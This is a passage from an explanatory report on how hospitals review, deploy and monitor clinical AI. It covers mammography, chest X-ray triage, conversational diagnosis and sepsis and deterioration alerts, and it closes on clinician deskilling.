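|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.50 | 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.695 |
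| 5% | 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.50 | 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.675 |

Review is worthwhile when p is 5% but not when it is 1%. The break-even value of p is (c + rR) ÷ (dL + rR), or about 1.4%.

At an error rate of 1%, most of the loss from review comes from rejecting good advice, not from staff time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Its rule has no separate term for correct outputs that reviewers make wrong, although the paper notes that a fuller model may need to include errors introduced during review. A hospital that left this term out would put the break-even error rate at 0.4%, and would review outputs with error rates between 0.4% and 1.4% at a net loss.

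The break-even point also depends on the reviewers. It rises to 4.3% if they detect 15.8% of errors, as the junior clinicians did when they looked for a language model's hallucinations. The intensive-care doctors at Imperial College London stopped or referred 92% of unsafe doses, which alone should lower the break-even point, but they also stopped 29% of safe doses. With both figures, it is 1.8%, higher than for reviewers who catch only half the errors.

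The rule compares reviewing an output with accepting it unreviewed. If the system is often wrong, the hospital also has to consider whether doctors would do better without it.

### Why the chance of error is hard to know for one patient

A developer's reported error rate of 1% is an average over patients with very different risks. In Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, radiologist Nina Kottler gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients move, and the tool is wrong on six of their scans and on four of the other 980. The average error rate is 1%, so under the rule nobody would review anything. Yet reviewing just those 20 scans would clearly be worthwhile, and would catch about three of the ten errors.

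A radiologist can see that a scan is blurred, but it is harder to spot other causes of error, such as a disease that was rare in the training data. The software's stated confidence helps only if it is accurate for the decision the hospital has to make. A chest X-ray tool might give a 99% probability that each of 14 possible abnormalities is absent. If those probabilities are accurate and the abnormalities are independent, there is still a 13% chance that at least one is present.

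Deciding whether the doctor or the system should judge a case also requires an estimate of how likely the doctor is to be right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sets out the standard rule for minimising errors, which is to pass a case to a human when the human is more likely than the model to be right. To apply this rule, a hospital would need to estimate both probabilities for the same patient.

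Software can try to learn which cases to leave to the AI. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, trained a routing model on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI predictions. For each possible abnormality, the model chose between the AI, an unaided radiologist and a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction. Using any one of these throughout gave about 92% accuracy. Routing gave 97.5% and sent 38% of cases to a radiologist.

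The routing model did equally well, however, when given only the type of abnormality and no information about the patient. It had apparently learned which reader was better at each kind of finding, not which patients the AI would get wrong. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' readings into one composite reader, so the gain might be smaller with individual doctors.

Their calculation assumes that radiologists perform as usual on the cases passed to them. Sarah Jabbour, who ran the earlier heat-map experiment, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. They chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure, with predictions from an AI that used X-rays, laboratory results and vital signs. For some clinicians, the researchers hid the AI's wrong predictions and instead displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

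Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) report in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that, for conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions recovered part of the loss, but clinicians were then significantly more likely to fail to give needed treatment than they were without AI. Perhaps they took a missing prediction as a hint that the disease was absent, although they had been told not to. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would let some wrong ones through.

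### One reader or two for a mammogram

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided part of this problem by having at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each one. In the trial's AI group, software scored the risk, and one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms while two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. If the second reader had been catching important cancers, removing that reader should have raised this rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results. The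 detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, from two readings per woman to roughly 1.1.

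The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

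The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing later. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 and the other group's interval cancer rate, the AI group's sensitivity would already have been 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused the women problems. According to the European position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help to settle this.

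The radiologists in MASAI may have made the omission errors seen in the laboratory, overlooking cancers that the software left unmarked, as the readers in Yan Chen's pilot study did. Any such losses were evidently small enough that the AI group still found more cancers overall. The trial cannot separate the effects of the risk scores and the marks, and it did not test leaving a mammogram entirely to the software.

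### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

If a system clears normal chest X-rays on its own, no person reads them. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system at five NHS hospital sites in a silent trial, in which the software ran in the background without affecting care. Over 12 months it classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses.

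Storey and colleagues report misses as 0.05% of all X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray the system has cleared, the relevant rate is 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400. A UK evaluation of different software, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, found 15 clinically significant disagreements among 9,821 cleared X-rays, or about one in 650.

If radiologists reread the X-rays that the AI had cleared and caught half the misses, they would have to read about 800 to catch one miss. At a minute each, that would take more than 13 hours. An estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited over 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). If the miss rate is right, there is a strong argument for letting the AI clear normal X-rays, because radiologists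 could spend those hours on X-rays that nobody has read.

That rate may be too low, because the software was compared with radiologists' reports, so an abnormality that both missed would not count. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients in which the AI's mistakes were more serious on average than the radiologists'. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's situation. He concludes that software reporting alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. When his team set the AI to catch at least 98% of abnormal X-rays, it made fewer critical misses than the radiologists had in their reports and could still clear between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable X-rays.

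A chest X-ray correctly reported as normal can still mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. They add that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray and that UK rules currently require a human to sign the report.

Once radiologists stop reading these X-rays, they also stop finding the software's mistakes by chance. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample. The sample would have to be large, because misses are rare. At a rate of one in 400, a sample of 1,000 cleared X-rays would contain two or three significant misses. If the software deteriorated and the rate doubled, the sample would contain about five, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

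### A physician who signs off later

Google built a restricted version of AMIE, its conversational system, so that a physician could sign off later. It questions the patient by text chat but may not offer a diagnosis or advice, and a second program checks every reply for advice before the patient sees it. AMIE then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads both alongside the transcript and can either edit and approve them or arrange a follow-up consultation.

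Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Two groups of clinicians did the same job as the AI system, AMIE, under the same restrictions. By an automated rating, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for early-career primary care physicians. The clinicians had no training in the unfamiliar format, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

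The reviewing physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They spent about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full consultation by text. But their edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. In terms of the rule, they spoiled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice. These counts do not measure how much each edit mattered, and the physicians did improve AMIE's follow-up plans. Vedadi and colleagues note that the reviewers had no specific training for the task and few ways to contact the patient.

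A physician who signs off later also depends on what the AI asked. AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians. If AMIE does not ask about a symptom and the patient does not mention it, the reviewer will not find it even in the full transcript. Summaries can also omit information. In one scenario, AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

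The 2026 follow-up, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used real patients but not delayed sign-off. A physician watched live as AMIE questioned each of 100 patients of a Boston clinic. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they added remarks three times, once to rule out a possible emergency. With only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%.

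In 16 (27%) of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed after the appointments, they reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. They could still question and examine the patient themselves, but under delayed sign-off, a physician too busy to read the summary would have to keep the patient waiting or approve the plan unread. A nationwide randomised study of AMIE in virtual care was still under way in August 2026, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

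### A second check after the doctor

The AI can also check the doctor. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two radiology readers judged each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, senior readers looked again at the areas it had marked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists plus an independent AI reader did better than two radiologists alone.

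The first readers see no marks, so the software cannot cause them to miss a cancer. The rule for review still applies, but p is now the chance that the doctor is wrong, and c is mostly the time spent reviewing flags. Smithsonian magazine gives an error rate of 3% to 5% for people reading diagnostic images. Suppose doctors make 40 errors in 1,000 images, and the software flags half of the errors and 5% of the correct readings. Someone then has to review 68 flags to find 20 errors.

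When a system checked 25,104 chest X-rays after radiologists had signed the reports, the number of flags was a problem in practice. According to ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, an external radiologist had to review a considerable number of disagreements. A second check therefore adds work, and is more useful to a hospital that wants fewer errors than to one that is short of radiologists.

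### Whether this carries over to emergencies

Most of these results come from preselected patients. Fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI had a cancer that screening found or missed. Before patients talked to AMIE, staff at the Boston clinic had excluded anyone who needed emergency care. Emergency departments take everyone, so fewer cases are safe to clear. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* cites a Danish study that included emergency patients and inpatients, in which only about 28% of the X-rays were normal. The software caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% of the normal ones, so radiologists would still have had to read about 92% of all the X-rays.

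An emergency patient's record also changes by the hour, whereas a mammogram is complete before anyone reads it. The bypass patient's sepsis score was well below the threshold just before his alert, so if the unit had sorted its patients then, it would have left him to the system. A decision to leave a patient unreviewed would therefore have to lapse whenever important new data came in, and staff would need a way to notice when expected data had not arrived.

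The break-even point depends on when the physician reviews the output. If the review comes after treatment has begun, and only a fifth of the harm is still avoidable, L falls from 100 to 20 and the break-even point rises from 1.4% to 6.7%. If treatment waits for the review, c increases instead, because patients with correct outputs also wait. If c rises from 0.2 to 2, the break-even point is 5%.

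In both cases the rule favours less review, although the system is no safer than before. With an error rate of 4%, the hospital would skip the review and accept an average of 4 units of harm per patient. It should then ask whether a doctor treating the patient without the system would cause less harm.

A second check fits emergency work better than clearing does, because the doctor can start treatment without waiting for it. The AI could also take a history from a stable patient in the waiting room, as long as a nurse has already looked for signs of danger. Some hospitals send alerts directly to a response team, which shortens the wait for a human check. How quickly someone must act on a flag depends on the finding. A radiologist who sees a flag for a small lung nodule the next morning can still call the patient back, but a patient with a collapsed lung may need treatment within minutes.

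## What happened to patients when hospitals used these systems

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that its AUROC was 0.63, not far above chance and much lower than Epic had reported.

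The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) and raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all inpatients (MedCity News, 2021). In 1,000 such hospital stays, 70 patients would have sepsis, and the model would find about 23 of them while alerting on almost 200 patients in total. Clinicians had already noticed most of the cases it found. Patients whom the model caught and a clinician had missed made up only 7% of those with sepsis, according to MedCity News.

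Epic disputed the study. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had used billing codes, which show that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay but not when it began. In a test based on these codes, an alert can count as a correct prediction even if the patient is already on antibiotics when it arrives.

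The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Wong and colleagues think this may have contributed to its poor results. In November 2022, Epic released the second version, the tree-based model described earlier, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes.

The new version is better. Wong and colleagues could compare the two models directly at the four health systems they studied because the old one kept running silently after the switch. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model's from 0.82 to 0.92. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the old model and 13% to 26% for the new one. For the cases it caught, the new model's score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics,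 a lactate test or a culture.

Those hours could matter. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in deaths. But Wong and colleagues found that the new version's AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 when they counted each prediction during a hospital stay separately. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better with either version.

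### Sepsis alerts and deaths in San Diego

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to patients after two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. They compared 5,065 septic patients from the two years before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

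The alerts went to nurses, who open patients' charts more often than doctors do. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see an alert only on opening that patient's chart. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average. COMPOSER limits alerts partly by labelling a patient "indeterminate" when the data look unlike anything in its training set. Nurses dismissed only about 6% of the alerts without giving a response, and for about 55% they said they would notify a doctor immediately.

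Boussina and colleagues estimated what would have happened without COMPOSER by projecting the earlier trend forward, adjusting for the season and how ill the patients were.

| Septic patients who | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | With COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received all the recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

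Mortality was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), equivalent to 22 lives in five months. More than half of that benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Mortality was only 0.8 percentage points lower than in the earlier period, equivalent to about nine lives.

The measured improvements in care also seem too small to account for 22 lives saved. About 58 more patients than forecast received all the recommended care, and about 21 more received antibiotics on time. Treatment may have become faster in ways these measures do not capture, and Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have made staff more aware of sepsis. Chance may also have contributed, since deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Five months is too short to show whether staff would keep responding once the alerts were no longer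 new.

Alerts would most plausibly save lives by prompting faster action, and Boussina and colleagues found some evidence of this. They used a model to estimate that an 80-year-old man with moderate illness would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses were more likely to notify a doctor about patients who looked septic, and those patients would probably have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

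The same difficulty affects the best-known result for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Boussina and colleagues describe a study by Adams and colleagues at five sites, in which patients had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert. Adams and colleagues did not randomise patients, and a doctor may confirm an alert sooner on a quiet shift or when the diagnosis is obvious, either of which would help the patient even without the alert. A randomised trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues found fewer deaths and shorter stays with a machine-learning sepsis alert, but it had only 142 patients.

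None of these studies shows what happened to patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that some may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

### Nurses who screen the alerts

Other systems warn of deterioration in general, usually defined as a transfer to intensive care or death. At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, these warnings go first to nurses working remotely, who review the flagged patients' records and alert the ward to the cases that concern them. According to Kaiser Permanente (2020), this spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

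In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, the software raised 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. Suppose a remote nurse screens these alerts, correctly dismissing 80% of the false ones and wrongly dismissing one true alert. The ward then receives 15 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so 43% are correct instead of 14%. The doctor on the ward then has much more reason to respond, even though the model is no more accurate.

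*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert than those in a comparison group (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If 20 in 100 such patients would have died without the programme, about 17 would die with it. The estimate is fairly precise, but the study was observational, so it may partly reflect other differences between the groups. Kaiser Permanente, which ran the programme, credits teamwork among its staff as well as the software.

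The remote nurse may have a better chance of checking the system's output than a doctor on a ward, because reviewing alerts is her job and she has no patient waiting at the bedside while she reads the record. The doctor has to fit the same review between other tasks. However, Kaiser Permanente's results do not show how many of the software's errors the nurses caught, because Escobar and colleagues evaluated the programme as a whole.

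### Patients just above and just below the threshold

The Epic Deterioration Index is the most widely available AI score of this kind. One academic hospital used it on four general medical units. Scores above a set threshold triggered an alert, and nurses and physicians had an agreed procedure to follow together. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the result with a regression discontinuity design.

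This method compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the alert goes off at 60, a patient who scores 61 and one who scores 59 are about equally ill, but only the first sets off an alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at 60 is therefore probably due to the alert and what staff did about it. Simply comparing patients with and without alerts would not isolate this effect, because patients with alerts are sicker.

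The main outcome was escalation, meaning a call to the rapid response team (staff with critical care skills who go to a ward when a patient gets worse), a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Among 963 patients near the threshold, the escalation rate was 10.4 percentage points lower for those just above it than for those just below (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The alert probably helped, but the benefit could have been anywhere from trivial to very large. The estimate applies only near the threshold and may be wrong for patients with much higher scores, whose condition staff can more easily see for themselves.

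Counting calls to the rapid response team as bad outcomes makes the result harder to interpret. Fewer calls could mean that fewer patients deteriorated, or that nurses and physicians who were already discussing a patient saw less need to call the team.

### A simple score that beat the AI

The index looks much less impressive when researchers test only its predictions. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Three of the scores use AI. The other three add up points for abnormal readings such as a fast heart rate, and a nurse can calculate them by hand.

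| Score | Type | AUROC | Median warning at the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 5 hours |

At a moderate-risk threshold, the free National Early Warning Score (NEWS) would have identified 370 more deteriorations than the Epic index while alerting on about 6,200 fewer patients. Each deterioration that a score never flagged counts as a warning time of zero, so a score that misses half the cases has a median warning time of zero.

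Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, so people without a stake in it need to confirm that it ranks first. Their involvement does not affect the comparison between the Epic index and NEWS. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models also tend to perform worse in other independent tests than the company reports.

### Alerts sent straight to a rapid response team

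The largest recent success also used this index. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, researchers followed 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among these patients was 23.1% before the hospitals introduced the system and 18.6% afterwards.

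The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, the software notifies the rapid response team directly, so nobody on the ward has to notice the alert and decide whether to call. The share of high-risk stays in which the team came rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

RWJBarnabas staff spent several years developing the programme at the group's main academic hospital, then rapidly introduced it at the other ten. A staggered start can help researchers separate a programme's effect from other changes over time. For example, if one hospital starts in January and another in July, a milder flu season that spring should reduce deaths at both, but any effect of the alerts should appear only at the hospital that already has them. This method works less well when most hospitals start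 close together, as they did here.

The fall in the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% is also larger than the effect the researchers estimated. It is a 24% reduction in the odds of death, but the researchers found an 18% reduction in the odds after adjusting for patients' risk. That would lower the original death rate to about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5.

The programme may also have led nurses to measure vital signs more often, which could have put more patients with brief abnormal readings in the highest-risk category. These patients would have been less ill on average than the others in the category, so its death rate would have fallen even if nobody's care had improved. Risk adjustment should correct for some of this.

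The researchers credit the whole programme, which included staff education and greater awareness of deterioration as well as the alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The figures support this. The team visited patients in about 12 more of every 100 high-risk stays, and the adjusted estimate implies about three fewer deaths per 100, which is a large effect to attribute to the visits alone. But the study cannot show how much each part contributed, or whether the same training and direct calls would have worked as well with NEWS.

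A hospital group could test whether an AI score helps patients more than NEWS by giving every site the same training and response team, then randomly assigning half of the sites to each score. A Canadian study compared wards before and after they introduced CHARTwatch, another deterioration alert, with wards that had no alerts during the same period. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports 13,649 admissions to general medicine in that study and 8,470 to the comparison wards. This design controls for changes that affect the whole hospital, but it can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the response.

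### Triage on arrival

Emergency departments also use AI to help decide who should be seen first. A triage nurse has to judge each patient's urgency within minutes, often from a short conversation and a set of vital signs. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Taylor and colleagues of a hospital that introduced an AI triage tool. Nurses became more accurate at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

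Advice may be easier to use at triage than elsewhere because the nurse has to assign a level of urgency anyway. The emergency doctors in Haifa had to open SHAKED separately. A mistake at triage can also be corrected if someone reassesses the patient in the waiting room. Faster movement through the department is a benefit in itself, but it does not mean that fewer patients died or had complications.

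### How a mediocre score can save more lives than an accurate one

An alert can save a patient only if the score flags them, staff have not already recognised the problem, someone acts in time, and acting earlier makes a difference. The expected number of lives saved is the number of patients multiplied by each of these chances. The table shows expected results for 1,000 patients about to deteriorate at each of three invented hospitals, assuming earlier treatment saves one in ten of those who receive it.

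| | Mediocre score, strong response | Accurate score, weak response | Accurate score, late alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the score identifies | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, staff had not yet noticed | 250 | 400 | 80 |
| Of these, staff act in time | 200 | 80 | 64 |
| Lives saved | 20 | 8 | 6 |

The hospital with the mediocre score saves the most lives because its staff act on 80% of the useful alerts, compared with 20% at the hospital with an accurate score and a weak response. Staff at the hospital with late alerts respond as reliably as those at the first, but they have already noticed nine in ten of the patients. The Michigan researchers found that Epic's first sepsis model also mostly identified cases that clinicians had already noticed.

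Even that model may have helped patients in the right setting. Boussina and colleagues cite a small, single-centre randomised trial in which patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days when the emergency department used the model. The alerts went to a pharmacist as well as the treating clinician, so the person preparing the antibiotics also knew about the risk. As of 2024, Boussina and colleagues knew of no other hospital that had repeated the result.

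Accuracy still matters, partly because a response team that finds nothing wrong at six visits out of seven will eventually respond more slowly. A hospital can have someone screen the alerts first, as Kaiser Permanente does, but it has to pay for the screening, and a better model would reduce that cost. At a hospital that already responds well to alerts, replacing a mediocre score with an accurate one is an obvious way to save more lives.

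Hospitals have tried several routes for these warnings:

| System | Who receives the alert first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, San Diego | Emergency nurse | Deaths 1.9 points below forecast |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse | 30-day mortality 0.84 times as high |
| Epic index, four medical units | Nurses and physicians together | Escalations 10.4 points lower near the threshold |
| Epic index, RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Odds of death 18% lower |

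These results cannot show which route is best, because the patients, outcomes and study designs all differ. In all the programmes, though, a particular person or team had to respond. Duke Health also sends its sepsis alerts to a rapid response team, according to TechTarget. However, Boussina and colleagues noted in 2024 that Duke's researchers had not yet reported patient outcomes.

The published results probably also give too favourable a picture of ordinary hospitals. A hospital that spends years refining a programme is more likely to evaluate it, and to publish if the evaluation goes well, than one that simply switches on an alert and may never find out whether it worked. Evidence is scarce even for devices that regulators have cleared. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357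 devices, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

### What hospitals should monitor after launch

Models can drift and response teams can lose staff, so a programme that works in its first year may stop working later. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use. In November 2026, Yesil's *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* described a review of 12 studies of AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but no study reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

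The review cannot establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears when the software goes live. Some of the hospitals may have had oversight arrangements that the researchers did not mention, particularly if they wrote their papers soon after launch. The result is still worrying, because a team that had planned for continuing oversight would have had good reason to describe it. The review offers a six-point checklist to fill this gap.

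Hospitals have little guidance on what to measure. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject, two-thirds of which were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it contained little guidance on specific measures.

Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are a slow way to detect a problem. San Diego's two emergency departments treated about 230 septic patients a month, of whom about 22 died. By chance alone, the number could easily be anywhere between 13 and 31. If COMPOSER's entire estimated benefit disappeared, there would be about four more deaths a month, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation without many months of data. A hospital therefore needs measures that change sooner:

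| What to measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Missing or implausible inputs | A broken data feed, or a renamed laboratory test |
| Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration | A model that no longer suits the hospital's patients |
| The same figures by ward, age, sex and ethnic group | A failure that the overall average hides |
| Alerts per nurse or team, and the share overridden | Growing alert fatigue |
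| Time from alert to a clinician at the bedside | A response that is weakening |
| Patients who deteriorated without an alert | Omission errors |
| Treatment of patients who had false alerts | Unnecessary antibiotics, tests or transfers |

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommend several of these measures. The time staff take to reach the bedside deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a model can remain accurate even when staff no longer respond promptly to its alerts. An override rate is of little use unless someone reviews a sample of the alerts.

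Successful treatment can also distort measures of accuracy. If an alert brings the response team to a patient who is about to deteriorate, and they treat him in time, he never goes to intensive care. The record then shows an alert with no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records may learn to give similar patients lower scores. Staff should therefore record what they found and did after each alert, so that reviewers can distinguish prevented deteriorations from false alarms.

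A hospital with a fixed threshold can also repeat the regression discontinuity analysis every year or two, comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below. This is cheap and doesn't require withholding alerts from patients who would normally trigger them, but it needs a lot of patients. The estimate for the Epic index was very imprecise even with nearly two years of data from four units, so small hospitals would have to pool their results.

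Frontline staff may notice problems that don't show up in the numbers. A nurse may know that alerts tend to arrive during shift handover, or that the score jumps whenever a patient returns from dialysis. Hospitals need a simple way for staff to report such problems, and someone with time to investigate them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a hospital should treat each update to a model as a formal change, test it against criteria set in advance, and be able to suspend the system or restore the earlier version if patients may be at risk. Before suspending it, the hospital would also have to tell staff how to watch for deterioration without the alerts, especially on wards where nurses rely on them. NEWS would be a practical substitute, because nurses can calculate it by hand.

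## Whether relying on AI weakens the skill that checking needs

Nurses can use NEWS instead when a hospital suspends a deterioration alert, but much of the work that AI assists has no such substitute. A doctor who looks for growths in the bowel needs the same trained eye to find them herself and to notice when the software has missed one.

Clinicians need practice to stay good at checking an AI system, and the system takes over some of the work that gave them that practice. If this argument is right, clinicians will gradually become less able to catch errors in hospitals that rely on them to do so. How much practice they lose depends on how the system is used. When software clears normal X-rays, radiologists no longer read those X-rays at all. A doctor using a polyp detector still does the entire examination, but she may look less carefully.

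### Losing a skill, never learning it and no longer needing it

Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task that kept it in practice. The Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* reports that nearly 75% of clinicians in an industry survey worried about it. A trainee who has always had a machine do the task may never acquire the ability, which Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) call "never skilling" in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Never skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because the hospital has no earlier performance to compare with, and harder to correct because the trainee has no earlier skill to relearn.

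Some losses of skill are harmless. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery could not open an abdomen to deal with a complication. He recalls in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that the technology improved until many of those complications no longer required open surgery. Robert Wachter, who co-wrote the JAMA warning about clinicians' vigilance, told AAMC that he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind.

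Ong and colleagues compare the worry about AI with the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' arithmetic. Schools adapted, but Ong and colleagues note that the comparison may be too comforting, because AI is moving into judgement and interpretation. A skill is safe to lose only when nobody needs it to catch the system's errors or to work without the system. Hardly anyone needs to check a calculator, but hospitals still expect doctors to check AI.

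### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

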